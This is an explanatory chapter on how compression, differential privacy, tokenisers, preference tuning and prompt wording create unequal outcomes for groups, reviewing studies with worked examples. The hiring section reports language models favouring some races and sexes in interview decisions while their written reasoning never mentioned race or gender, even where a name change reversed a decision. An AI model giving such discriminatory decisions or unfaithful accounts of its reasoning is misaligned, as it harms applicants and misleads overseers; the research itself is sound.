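Repeating a long training run may take too much compute, so Ganesh and colleagues suggest measuring fairness at many epochs of a single run. In their census task, scores from epochs 100 to 300 of one run had almost the same distribution as final scores from 200 separate runs. The largest difference between the cumulative distributions was 0.07. This shortcut depends on data order being the main source of variation, so developers should check it with a few full runs before using it for a different kind of model.

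Someone who trains many models can also pick the one with the smallest gap between groups, but part of that model's advantage may be luck in the validation data. In NH-Fair, a method called DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer, seemed to improve results for both groups on all seven datasets when measured on validation data, but on only two when measured on test data. An unbiased estimate of the chosen model's gap requires data that wasn't used to choose the model.

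Chance matters much less after training. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept a 4-billion-parameter language model fixed and changed only the precision of its arithmetic. A common faster setting reversed 41 of 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another, and the two groups of affected people only partly overlapped. None of the main fairness verdicts changed, but with survey weights applied, one gap moved from 0.04999 to just above the passing limit of 0.05.

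## Compression and privacy protection

Developers often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or train it in a way that limits what it can reveal about the people in its training data. Either change may lower accuracy slightly overall but much more for one group.

### How compression changes decisions

Pruning sets a model's least important parameters to zero. The developer usually chooses those with the smallest absolute values (half of all the parameters, say) and often continues training so that the others can compensate. Quantisation keeps all the parameters but stores each with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits.

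The simplest kind of quantisation rounds each parameter to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. With b bits, a common spacing for a block of parameters is

s = largest absolute value in the block / (2^(b−1) − 1)

Quantization can round each weight to a multiple of a step size, which is the largest absolute weight divided by 7 for 4 bits or by 127 for 8 bits. In a hypothetical example, a lender's model multiplies three features by the weights 2, −1.5 and 0.2 and approves anyone whose total is above zero. Pruning removes the 0.2. Rounding to 4 bits uses steps of 2/7, so −1.5 becomes −1.43 and 0.2 becomes 0.29.

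| Applicant's features | Original score | Pruned | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1, 0, 1 | 2.20 | 2.00 | 2.29 | 2.20 |
| B: 0.7, 1, 1 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| C: 0.6, 1, 1 | −0.10 | −0.30 | 0.06 | −0.09 |

Pruning reverses the decision about applicant B, and 4-bit rounding reverses the one about applicant C. Neither changes the decision about applicant A, because A's score is far from the decision boundary at zero. Compression will therefore change more decisions for a group with many members near the boundary. Some of those changes will correct earlier mistakes, so the group's accuracy may fall by much less than the share of its decisions that change.

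### Early evidence from pruning

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) pruned networks while training them to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs. Removing 95% of the parameters lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the false positive rate rose by 49.5% of its original value for men and by 6.3% for women. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training set and blond women 14%, so the team concluded that compression preserves overall performance by worsening performance on rare groups.

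Converting the relative changes into error rates gives a less clear picture:

| | Men, original | Men, pruned | Women, original | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond but missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |

The large relative increase in men's false positive rate amounts to less than half a percentage point, because the rate started so low. Missed cases rose more for women than for men. The rarity of blond men also can't directly explain the extra false positives, which by definition involve men who are not blond. The experiment shows that pruning raises error rates unevenly, but which sex was affected more depends on the type of error.

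Hooker and colleagues also compared 30 compressed networks with 30 uncompressed ones and identified the images on which the two groups' most common answers differed. There were 5,057 such images at 95% pruning and about 400 with 8-bit quantisation. The uncompressed networks classified about half of them correctly, no better than guessing. Rare attributes were over-represented among these images, so the team suggests that auditors without group labels inspect these images first.

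Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, gave a mathematical explanation. If pruning changes the parameters by a total distance Δ, the increase in group a's loss is at most about

‖g_a‖Δ + ½λ_aΔ²

Here g_a is the slope of the group's loss at the end of training, and λ_a is the loss's greatest curvature, which measures how quickly the slope can change. An upper limit on the curvature includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the model's estimated probability of the positive label. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so people near the decision boundary can contribute about 25 times as much to the limit as people for whom p is 0.99.

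The slope of a group's loss depends on the group's size. When training has settled, the slope of the overall loss is zero, so the slopes for two groups must cancel after weighting by size. If one group supplies 80% of the data and the other 20%, the smaller group's slope is four times as steep. In a network that fits every training example almost perfectly, both slopes are close to zero and this part of the explanation matters little. The formula also gives only an upper limit, so a group with a steep slope may lose little.

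Tran's team tested the theory with a network that classified the ethnicity of faces. As they pruned more parameters, accuracy for "White" faces (42% of the data) held steady or rose, while accuracy for "Others" (7%) fell sharply. But the groups in this test were also the labels, so a pruned network that predicted "White" more often would produce the same pattern.

In another test the groups were age bands, and pruning did not widen the accuracy gap between them. Without correction, the gap between the most and least accurately classified age bands was 17.9 percentage points at 30% pruning and 13.4 at 90%. Tran and colleagues then required each group's loss to match the overall loss when they retrained the pruned network. At 90% pruning this reduced the gap to 5.0 points, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%.

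### Language models that change their answers

Quantisation is now a standard way to run language models on limited hardware. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 10 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared five quantised versions of each model, four at 4 bits and one at 8 bits, with the original on 13 bias benchmarks containing about 85,000 questions.

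The BBQ benchmark includes questions about people from different groups that don't give enough information to answer, so the unbiased response is that the answer can't be determined. Hua's team recorded whether each response changed from biased to unbiased, or the reverse, after quantisation. If 100 of 1,000 responses become biased and another 100 become unbiased, the overall bias score may not change, even though a fifth of the responses have.

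Up to 21% of responses flipped on benchmarks where the overall bias score did not change significantly. By comparison, the change in arithmetic precision that Zhang and Chu tested reversed about 0.02% of decisions.

The 21% figure comes from a test of longer conversations in which another language model, LLaMA Guard 3, judged the responses. A graduate student checked the accuracy of these judgments by labelling 400 responses from other benchmarks. When LLaMA Guard 3 detected a change between safe and unsafe, it was correct 64% of the time overall, but only 40% to 55% of the time on three of the five sets of questions. When it detected no change, it was correct 88% of the time. The student did not check the conversation test, so the true flip rate on that test could be well below 21%. On BBQ and a word-association test, which offer fixed answers and need no judge, 13% to 14% of responses flipped.

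Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. For questions with fixed answers, the researchers measured uncertainty by normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K

K is the number of possible answers and pₖ is the share of probability the model gives to answer k. H is 0 if one answer has all the probability and 1 if every answer is equally likely. With two answers, a 55:45 split gives an H of 0.99 and a 95:5 split gives 0.29. On BBQ, 21% of responses with H above 0.66 changed, compared with 6% of those at or below 0.33. On a benchmark about social stigma, the models gave almost all the probability to one answer, and fewer than 1% of responses changed.

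To test whether uncertainty causes flipping, Hua's team fine-tuned the smallest model to be more or less certain before quantising it. Greater uncertainty led to more flips. This supports a causal link, although the fine-tuning may have changed other properties of the model.

The number of bits affected bias scores more than the size of the model did. About 2% of the overall bias scores changed significantly with 8 bits, compared with 9% to 13% with 4 bits, depending on the method. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Quantisation also changed which models looked least biased, so a developer who compares models at full precision may choose the wrong one to deploy in compressed form.

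### Do the changes favour particular groups?

The largest shifts that Hua and colleagues emphasise are net changes in the share of biased answers on BBQ. Quantizing Qwen 2.5 0.5B to 4 bits made about 29% of its answers to questions about men biased and 10% unbiased, a net rise of 18.6 percentage points. Quantizing Qwen 2.5 14B to 4 bits reduced the share of biased answers to questions about short people by 14.1 points.

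These figures come from two different models, so they do not show that one group gained while another lost. In the smaller model, the result for women also worsened, by 17.0 points. The results for Qwen 2.5 14B are better evidence of uneven effects. Averaged over its five quantised versions, biased answers fell by 10.3 points for short people and rose by 7 points for men. However, only 64 of the questions concerned short people, and across all the models, biased answers fell by an average of only 1.1 points for short people and rose by 1.6 for men.

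Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, found that quantisation mostly preserved patterns of bias between groups. They applied seven quantisation settings to each of four models and compared results by gender, race and religion. The category with the most bias before quantisation usually still had the most afterwards. On a test of identifying who a pronoun refers to, the accuracy gap between men and women generally changed by less than 3 points.

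The exceptions arose mainly when models had to write an answer. When asked to choose between people from different groups, heavily quantised models were less likely to decline and favoured some groups more. With one quantisation method, the bias score of LLaMA 3.1 8B on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 3.8 to 5.7 at 8 bits, 7.0 at 4 bits and 13.0 at 3 bits, while that of Qwen 2.5 14B hardly changed. Using 8 bits is therefore safer on average, but it can still make a particular model more biased.

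Some tests instead compare the probabilities that a model gives to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. Quantisation appeared to reduce bias on these tests. Marcuzzi and colleagues attribute this to the models becoming less confident about both kinds of sentence.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Marcuzzi's team compared broad groups by their average scores, which can stay the same while many individual answers change. Hua's team tracked changes in each answer and looked at much narrower groups, where large shifts are easier to find but estimates are less reliable.

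### Adding a fairness penalty to quantisation

Quantisation methods can take bias into account as they round. GPTQ, a widely used method, rounds a layer's parameters one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to offset the error. Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025), in *Fair-GPTQ*, added a penalty to this procedure. For a layer with original parameters W, it looks for quantised parameters W′ that minimise

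‖WX₀ − W′X₀‖² + ‖WX₁ − W′X₁‖² + α‖W′(X₀ − X₁)‖²

X₀ and X₁ represent a stereotyped sentence and its anti-stereotyped counterpart. The first two terms keep the layer's outputs close to the originals. The third term, weighted by α, makes the outputs for the two sentences more alike. The researchers used 4,212 sentence pairs.

They tested the models on UnQover, a benchmark of ambiguous questions to which "unknown" is the correct answer. The table gives the percentage correct.

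| Model | Original | GPTQ, 4-bit | Fair-GPTQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.6 | 33.3 | 58.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct | 30.1 | 14.0 | 26.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 66.7 | 70.1 | 77.8 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 24.9 | 27.6 | 26.7 |

Of these four models, all but base Mistral improved on ordinary GPTQ. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the improvement came with a drop of about two percentage points on a test of general language ability. Its UnQover score rose to 75.5% with α at 0.25 but fell to 39.5% at 0.5, so the penalty needs careful tuning.

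A model could score well on UnQover by answering "unknown" more often. BBQ also includes questions that supply enough information for a definite answer. On these questions, Proskurina and colleagues' Fair-GPTQ reduced the bias of an older model, OPT-6.7B, for nationality, gender and religion but increased it for disability and race. A developer who adopts Fair-GPTQ would still need to check each group separately.

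### Training with differential privacy

Outsiders can sometimes work out from a model's outputs whether a particular person was in its training data. Differential privacy limits this risk. A randomised training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

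A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Including one person's data can multiply the chance of any result by at most about 2.7 when ε = 1 and about 148 when ε = 5, ignoring δ, which is usually tiny.

DP-SGD achieves this by changing stochastic gradient descent. It limits how much each example can influence a training step, then hides what influence remains behind random noise. Each step works as follows:

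1. For each example in the batch, compute the gradient g, the slope of that example's loss.
2. Clip the gradient to a maximum length C by replacing g with g × min(1, C/‖g‖).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σC and divide by the number of examples.
4. Update the parameters with the result.

With C = 1, a gradient of length 0.5 is unchanged, while one of length 4 is reduced to a quarter of its length. Difficult examples tend to have longer gradients. For the loss log(1 + e^(−ys)), the slope with respect to the score has size 1/(1 + e^(ys)). The size is 0.12 when the model favors the correct label by a score of 2, and 0.88 when it favors the wrong label by the same amount.

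Suppose a batch contains eight people from group A, each with a gradient of length 0.5, and two from group B, each with a gradient of length 4. The groups pull one parameter in opposite directions. Before clipping, A's total pull is 4 and B's is 8, so the parameter moves in B's favour. After clipping with C = 1, A's pull is still 4 but B's is only 2, so on average the parameter moves in A's favour. With σ = 0.8, the noise is 10% as large as B's original pull but 40% as large as its clipped pull.

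### From small groups to large gradients

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) were the first to show that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. In one experiment, they trained a network to classify gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces. DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces.

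To find out why, they trained networks on handwritten digits after cutting the number of eights from 5,851 to 500:

| Training method | Accuracy on the digit 8 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise | 77% |

Accuracy on the digit 2, which remained common, was still 98% with both clipping and noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that the rare digit's large gradients can overcome the noise unless they are clipped. Once clipped, they are about the same size as the noise and can no longer correct the network.

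Developers can't easily solve this by repeating examples from the smaller group or giving them more weight. A repeated example can influence the model more than DP-SGD's privacy calculation assumes, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Differentially private training can also reduce accuracy more for groups that are not minorities. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, trained models to predict income from Dutch census records with almost equal numbers of men and women. With differential privacy, accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points for men (from 80.1% to 64.8%) and by 4.7 for women (from 77.4% to 72.8%). On US census records, where men were the majority, accuracy fell by 7.4 points for men and 2.8 for women. Men had larger gradients on average in both datasets.

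Xu and colleagues explain this with a limit on the expected error in a group's gradient. In a simplified version of DP-SGD, if the group has n examples in the batch, the error is at most

(1/n) × (C/ε + Σ max(0, ‖gᵢ‖ − C))

The first term comes from the noise and the second from clipping. In the batch above, with C = 1 and ε = 1, the limit is 0.125 for group A and 3.5 for group B. Raising C to 4 ends the clipping and lowers B's limit to 2, but the extra noise raises A's to 0.5. A single value of C therefore cannot suit both groups. The limit depends on a group's size through n and on its difficulty through the length of its gradients.

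A later theoretical analysis, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), also identifies clipping and data imbalance as sources of the gap. It adds that the gap can arise when informative features are stronger in one group's data than in another's.

Xu's team proposed giving each group its own clipping limit:

Cₖ = C₀ × (1 + share of group k's gradients longer than C₀ / share of all gradients longer than C₀)

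If the groups are equally large and half of group B's gradients exceed C₀ but none of group A's do, B's limit is 3C₀ and A's is C₀. The noise has to be large enough for the highest limit, so group A gets stronger privacy than group B. The method also requires everyone's group label during training.

### The dispute over tuning

Some of the damage may come from poorly chosen settings. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a network on the digit data with 500 eights, and Xu's team did the same with a network of the same size at a similar privacy level. Accuracy on the eights was 77% in the first study and 25% in the second. One difference was the learning rate, which was 0.05 in the first and 0.01 in the second.

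In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues argued that private training with DP-SGD reduces performance more for some groups than others mainly because researchers reuse settings that worked for ordinary training. When the team chose settings specifically for DP-SGD, the gaps between groups did not necessarily widen. They measured performance by AUC, whereas most earlier studies had used accuracy.

In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested this claim on six datasets with ε = 5. They first trained models with DP-SGD using the best settings for ordinary training, adjusting only the clipping limit. They then also tuned the learning rate, batch size, length of training, activation function and optimiser, choosing the settings with the best overall performance. The table shows how the gap between groups changed.

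| Dataset | Accuracy gap, reused settings | Accuracy gap, after tuning | AUC gap, reused settings | AUC gap, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | wider | partly reduced | no significant increase | no improvement |
| LSAC (bar exam results) | no significant increase | reduced | no significant increase | no improvement |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | wider | increase eliminated | wider | increase eliminated |
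| ACSEmployment (employment) | no significant increase | no improvement | wider | no improvement |
| CelebA (gender) | wider | no improvement | wider | partly reduced |
| MNIST (digits) | wider | no improvement | wider | no improvement |

Tuning improved overall performance on every dataset, but it eliminated the increase in either gap only on COMPAS. The conclusion also depends on the measure. DP-SGD widened the gap in accuracy but not in AUC on Adult, and the gap in AUC but not in accuracy on ACSEmployment.

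Demelius and colleagues' reanalysis of de Oliveira's results helps explain the disagreement. DP-SGD with reused settings had significantly widened the AUC gap on only two of five datasets, so tuning had little to correct on the others. Tuning helped on one income dataset but not on Adult. De Oliveira's team was right that the uneven performance loss is not inevitable, but developers can't rely on tuning to remove it.

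Demelius's team also tested a version of DP-SGD that preserves the direction of each step by shrinking all the gradients by the same factor, instead of clipping only the long ones. In the batch above, dividing every gradient by 4 would leave A with a pull of 1 and B with a pull of 2. The parameter would still tend to move in B's favour, but both pulls would be weaker relative to the noise. After tuning, this version had a significantly smaller accuracy gap than standard DP-SGD on two of the six datasets.

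Tuning directly on the private model is still worthwhile, since it improves accuracy and sometimes fairness. But every trial uses the private data, and the choice of settings can reveal something about the people in it. The ε of 5 in these experiments covers only one training run, not the search over up to 384 combinations of settings. A developer who wants a strict guarantee would have to make the search private too, and methods for this are still at an early stage.

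## Design choices in language models

Compression and private training can affect almost any kind of model. Developers of language models also decide how to split text into units, whose preferences to train on and what instructions to give the finished model. Any of these decisions can disadvantage a group, although the mix of training text could often also explain the disadvantage.

### How text becomes tokens

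Before a language model processes any text, software called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single bytes. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token.

Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, counted the tokens in translations of the same sentences. GPT-4's tokeniser has a token for every word of "Have a great day!" but builds some of the Portuguese and Italian words from pieces:

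| Language | Tokens | Count | Relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Have / a / great / day / ! | 5 | 1.0 |
| Portuguese | Ten / ha / um / ó / t / imo / dia / ! | 8 | 1.6 |
| Italian | Vi / aug / uro / una / bu / ona / giorn / ata / ! | 9 | 1.8 |

The ratio in the last column is the language's token premium. Over about 2,000 translated sentences, GPT-4's premium was 1.48 for Portuguese, 3.04 for Standard Arabic and 15.05 for Shan, a language of Myanmar.

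Most tokenisers learn their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025, *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*). The procedure starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in the training text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. If the first merges are b + a and then ba + b, the text "babab" shrinks from five tokens to two (ba and bab). The most frequent pair rarely comes from a language that makes up little of the training text, so that language's words stay split into short tokens.

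### Price, speed and usable context

At a fixed price per token, a premium of 2 doubles the cost of a text. It also halves how much text fits in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) estimated that a hypothetical customer-service bot handling 100,000 chats on GPT-4o would cost 56,640 rupees a month in English, 102,829 in Marathi and 283,601 in Odia.

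*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) found that GPT-5's tokeniser uses a median of 1.88 times as many tokens for African languages as for English. The highest ratio was 8.92, for Bambara written in the N'Ko script, which means a context window holds only 11% as much text as in English.

The effect on speed is less certain. Somide assumes that the time to generate an answer grows in proportion to the number of tokens in it. Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, an older model that reads a whole passage at once, and found that Shan took just under twice as long as English, despite needing nearly 19 times as many tokens. Chat models write their answers one token at a time, so a proportional delay is more plausible for long answers than for long questions.

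*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) found that even French, a widely used language, needs 31% to 58% more tokens than English on seven current tokenisers. Long conversations can increase the difference in cost. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google charges $2 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. If an AI agent adds 5,000 tokens of English text at each turn and resends the whole conversation, the prompt passes this threshold at turn 41. The same conversation in French, with 41% more tokens, passes it at turn 29. From turn 29 to turn 40, the French input costs 2.8 times as much as the English.

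A tokeniser's premium for a language is relative to its own English token count, so a low premium can be misleading. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 share a tokeniser with a French premium of 1.45, compared with 1.58 for Llama 3. But their tokeniser splits all text more finely, so Llama 3 needs about 30% fewer tokens for the same French text. *M-GATE* (2026) gives a similar warning about Claude 4.7 and 4.8. The price of a whole document is therefore a better basis for comparing providers.

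### Unbalanced training or the encoding itself?

Serval tested whether unbalanced training causes the premium by training tokenisers on equal amounts of European Parliament text and varying only the share of French. The premium fell from about 1.82 with no French to 1.17 with 25% French. Increasing the share from 25% to 75% reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and raised the English count by 3.8%. Imbalance is therefore a cause of the gap, and including a modest share of a language can remove most of the effect of imbalance.

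Balanced training data does not ensure that tokenisers encode all languages equally efficiently. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 monolingual tokenisers across 97 languages. Token counts for the same content varied widely between languages, even when the tokenisers had the same amount of training data and the same vocabulary size.

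Part of the variation in token counts between languages comes from how tokenisers handle spaces. Most cannot merge tokens across a space, which limits compression in languages that use many short words. Removing this restriction lowered token counts and made them more even across languages. Choosing a different vocabulary size for each language also reduced the variation significantly, but using a larger vocabulary for every language did not.

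The similarity between training and test text was the best predictor of token counts in the team's regressions. But when the team retrained tokenisers for seven languages on text with matching content, the counts changed by only about 1%, so similarity may not cause the gap.

Another source of inequality is UTF-8, the standard way to store text as bytes. It uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Cyrillic or Arabic letter and three for a Chinese or Burmese character. Some models read bytes directly and have no learned vocabulary, so unbalanced tokeniser training cannot affect them. Petrov and colleagues found that they still have premiums:

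| Language | Characters relative to English | Bytes relative to English | GPT-4 tokens relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 1.04 | 1.89 | 2.64 |
| Standard Arabic | 0.88 | 1.60 | 3.04 |
| Simplified Chinese | 0.34 | 0.93 | 1.91 |
| Shan | 1.42 | 3.94 | 15.05 |

Bulgarian needs about as many characters as English, so nearly all of its byte premium comes from UTF-8. Shan needs more characters, partly because its diacritics count separately, and each character takes three bytes. The further increase in the last column comes from the learned vocabulary. GPT-4's tokeniser encodes the three bytes of the English word "you" as one token, but it needs 9 tokens for the 12 bytes of one Shan equivalent.

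A better tokeniser vocabulary can largely remove a script's disadvantage. Arimbur and colleagues compared the same strings in South Asian scripts and in Latin letters. With GPT-4's tokeniser, the Latin version needed 25% to 53% as many tokens. With GPT-4o's, the two versions' token counts were within about 10% of each other for most languages, even though the underlying UTF-8 encoding was the same.

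The improvement did not reach every language. These are the premiums for five languages of India:

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Mistral Nemo | Sarvam-1 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.79 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| Urdu | 4.36 | 1.66 | 1.76 | 7.41 | 1.53 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 12.93 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 12.45 | 11.78 | 1.81 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.87 | 2.06 | 1.78 |

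The Indian company Sarvam AI built the last two of the five tokenisers for Indian languages, but only the later one handles Urdu and Santali well. Mizo needs nearly twice as many tokens as English on all five, even though it uses Latin letters.

### Fairer tokenisers

Foroutan and colleagues changed byte-pair encoding so that each step merges the most frequent pair in the language with the worst compression so far. They measured inequality in token counts with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens for the same content. Across 30 languages, the coefficient fell from 0.064 to 0.007, with almost no change in overall compression.

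They also trained 3-billion-parameter language models using two milder versions of the method and found no systematic loss of accuracy in 22 languages. This is weak evidence, because the models scored close to chance in several languages. In Tamil, for example, the model with the ordinary tokeniser scored 31.3%, and guessing would have given 31.25%. The main comparison also leaves out the version that achieved the 89% reduction.

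Changing the tokeniser of an existing model is difficult. Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's vocabulary, but the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43. A provider could instead count tokens with a fairer tokeniser when billing. Petrov and colleagues point out that this would equalise prices but not speed or usable context, so they recommend training new models with fair tokenisers.

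Equal token counts across languages would not guarantee equal accuracy. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) found that speakers of many languages paid more for OpenAI's models and got poorer results. But a language with little training text is likely to have both high token counts and low accuracy, so the extra tokens may not cause the poor results. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tools for testing tokenisers, comes with a warning that its fairness measures cover token costs, not a model's ability in each language. Experiments so far have isolated the tokeniser as a cause of unequal cost but not of unequal accuracy.

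### Whose preferences a model learns

A newly trained language model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it first on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on comparisons between answers (preference tuning). Many developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how much a reviewer would like an answer to a given prompt. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

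If r₁ is the reward model's score for the preferred answer and r₂ its score for the other one, the usual loss is

log(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

In a hypothetical example, 80% of reviewers belong to a group that chooses answer A over answer B nine times in ten, and the other 20% belong to a group that chooses B nine times in ten. A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons, so the reward model's loss is lowest when it scores A higher than B by log(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. The reward model gives each answer a single score, so training pushes the assistant towards A for everyone, including the people who prefer B.

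The reviewers can be people or another model. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) studied four assistants, one trained on human judgements and three on GPT-4's. They note that OpenAI described the people who judged answers for InstructGPT, an early assistant, as mostly English speakers from the US and Southeast Asia. Most later collections of human preferences don't report who the judges were.

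### Dialects, languages and countries

Ryan and colleagues tested the models before and after each stage of training. In one test, a model had to guess a secret word from the transcript of a game in which a player gave clues to it in American, Indian or Nigerian English. Before fine-tuning, the models guessed about 5% to 8% of the words, and their accuracy differed by about 1 percentage point between dialects. Supervised fine-tuning of one of them, Mistral 7B, to make OpenChat raised accuracy by 36.3 points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian and 20.3 for Indian. Among the fine-tuned assistants, the gap between dialects reached 17.1 points. Where the researchers could separate the stages, preference tuning had a much smaller effect.

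These results do not prove that fine-tuning made the models worse at understanding Indian or Nigerian English relative to American English. A model that gets only 8% of answers right cannot have a 17-point gap. The original model may already have understood American English better but been unable to follow the game's instructions. In that case, fine-tuning would have revealed a difference that came from the original training text. The examples for each dialect also came from different conversations, so the clues for some dialects may have been harder.

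Fine-tuning often helped in languages other than English. The assistant Tülu improved at answering questions in six of nine languages. Its developers had intended an English assistant, but 13.1% of its fine-tuning data was not in English. Another assistant, Zephyr, was fine-tuned on data that was 99.9% English, and it became significantly worse in six of the nine languages. The mix of languages in the training data likely explains this difference.

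The assistants' answers to opinion questions also moved towards those of Americans. On 245 survey questions, Llama 2's answers originally agreed more with those of respondents in Nigeria than with those of respondents in the US, by 2.5 points. After fine-tuning and preference tuning, they agreed more with those of the US respondents, by 3.5 points.

A reward model's preferences do not always carry over to the language model tuned with it. Ryan and colleagues used the reward model behind the assistant Starling to score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. The reward model's ranking of countries closely matched a 2017 poll of US adults (correlation 0.93). Yet Starling's own ranking hardly matched its reward model's and remained close to that of Mistral 7B, the model it was built from. Ryan and colleagues suggest that such questions rarely came up in preference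 tuning, so the reward model could not change those answers.

The study used published models that differed in several ways at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of any single choice. To measure one choice's effect, developers would have to train the same model twice, changing only the reviewers or only the example answers between runs.

A model can understand a dialect well and still be prejudiced against its speakers. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) links such prejudice to models' decisions about people. A test that only measures comprehension, such as the guessing game, would miss this prejudice.

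### Hiring decisions that depend on the instructions

The instructions given to a trained model can also create a gap between groups. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job applicants. They used real résumés and changed only the names, to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, as in earlier studies, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

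Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's racial gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the main experiments, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

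Small changes to the prompt had hard-to-predict effects. When the researchers asked the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering, the racial gap disappeared. It returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of applicants. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where changing the name reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision.

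Some of this variation may come from how many people a model accepts, since a model that accepts or rejects nearly everyone cannot have a large gap in interview rates. In the selective test, the researchers had to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost every applicant. An instruction that moves more applicants close to the decision boundary can therefore reveal an existing preference. Compression similarly changes more decisions about borderline cases.

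The context triggered the gaps, since the model and the résumés stayed the same. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description were responsible, but the gaps were about as large without those phrases. The experiment does not show where the underlying preference came from. Possible sources include the original training text, fine-tuning and preference tuning. The prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gaps could differ in current hiring systems.

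Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps by editing the models' internal calculations. They first found a direction u in the model's internal numbers that separates text about one group from text about another. They then moved every input to the midpoint b along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the list of internal numbers before the edit, and v′ is the list afterwards. If the two groups average 4 and 2 along u, the edit sets everyone's value along u to 3. In four open models, the edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

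The edit also worked when the résumé signalled race only through membership of a university's alumni network, although the researchers had found u using different texts. This suggests the models inferred race from the university. An employer who removes names from résumés may therefore leave the gap in place. However, the edit requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't normally have.

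### Applications written by a model

Employers who screen applications with a language model may favour applicants who used one to write them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) examines this problem. This preference could create a gap between groups even if the model had no information about anyone's group.

Suppose a résumé written by a model has a 30% chance of an interview and an equally good one written by a person has a 20% chance. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B use a model, their interview rates will be 26% and 23%. Removing names and universities would not close this gap, because it comes from writing style.

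Model-written résumés may get more interviews because they are clearer, rather than because the screening model prefers its own style. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton found that algorithmic help with writing résumés increased hiring. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need to compare human-written and model-written versions of each résumé that contain the same facts, and have people judge the quality of both without knowing which is which.

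## How an audit can tell the causes apart

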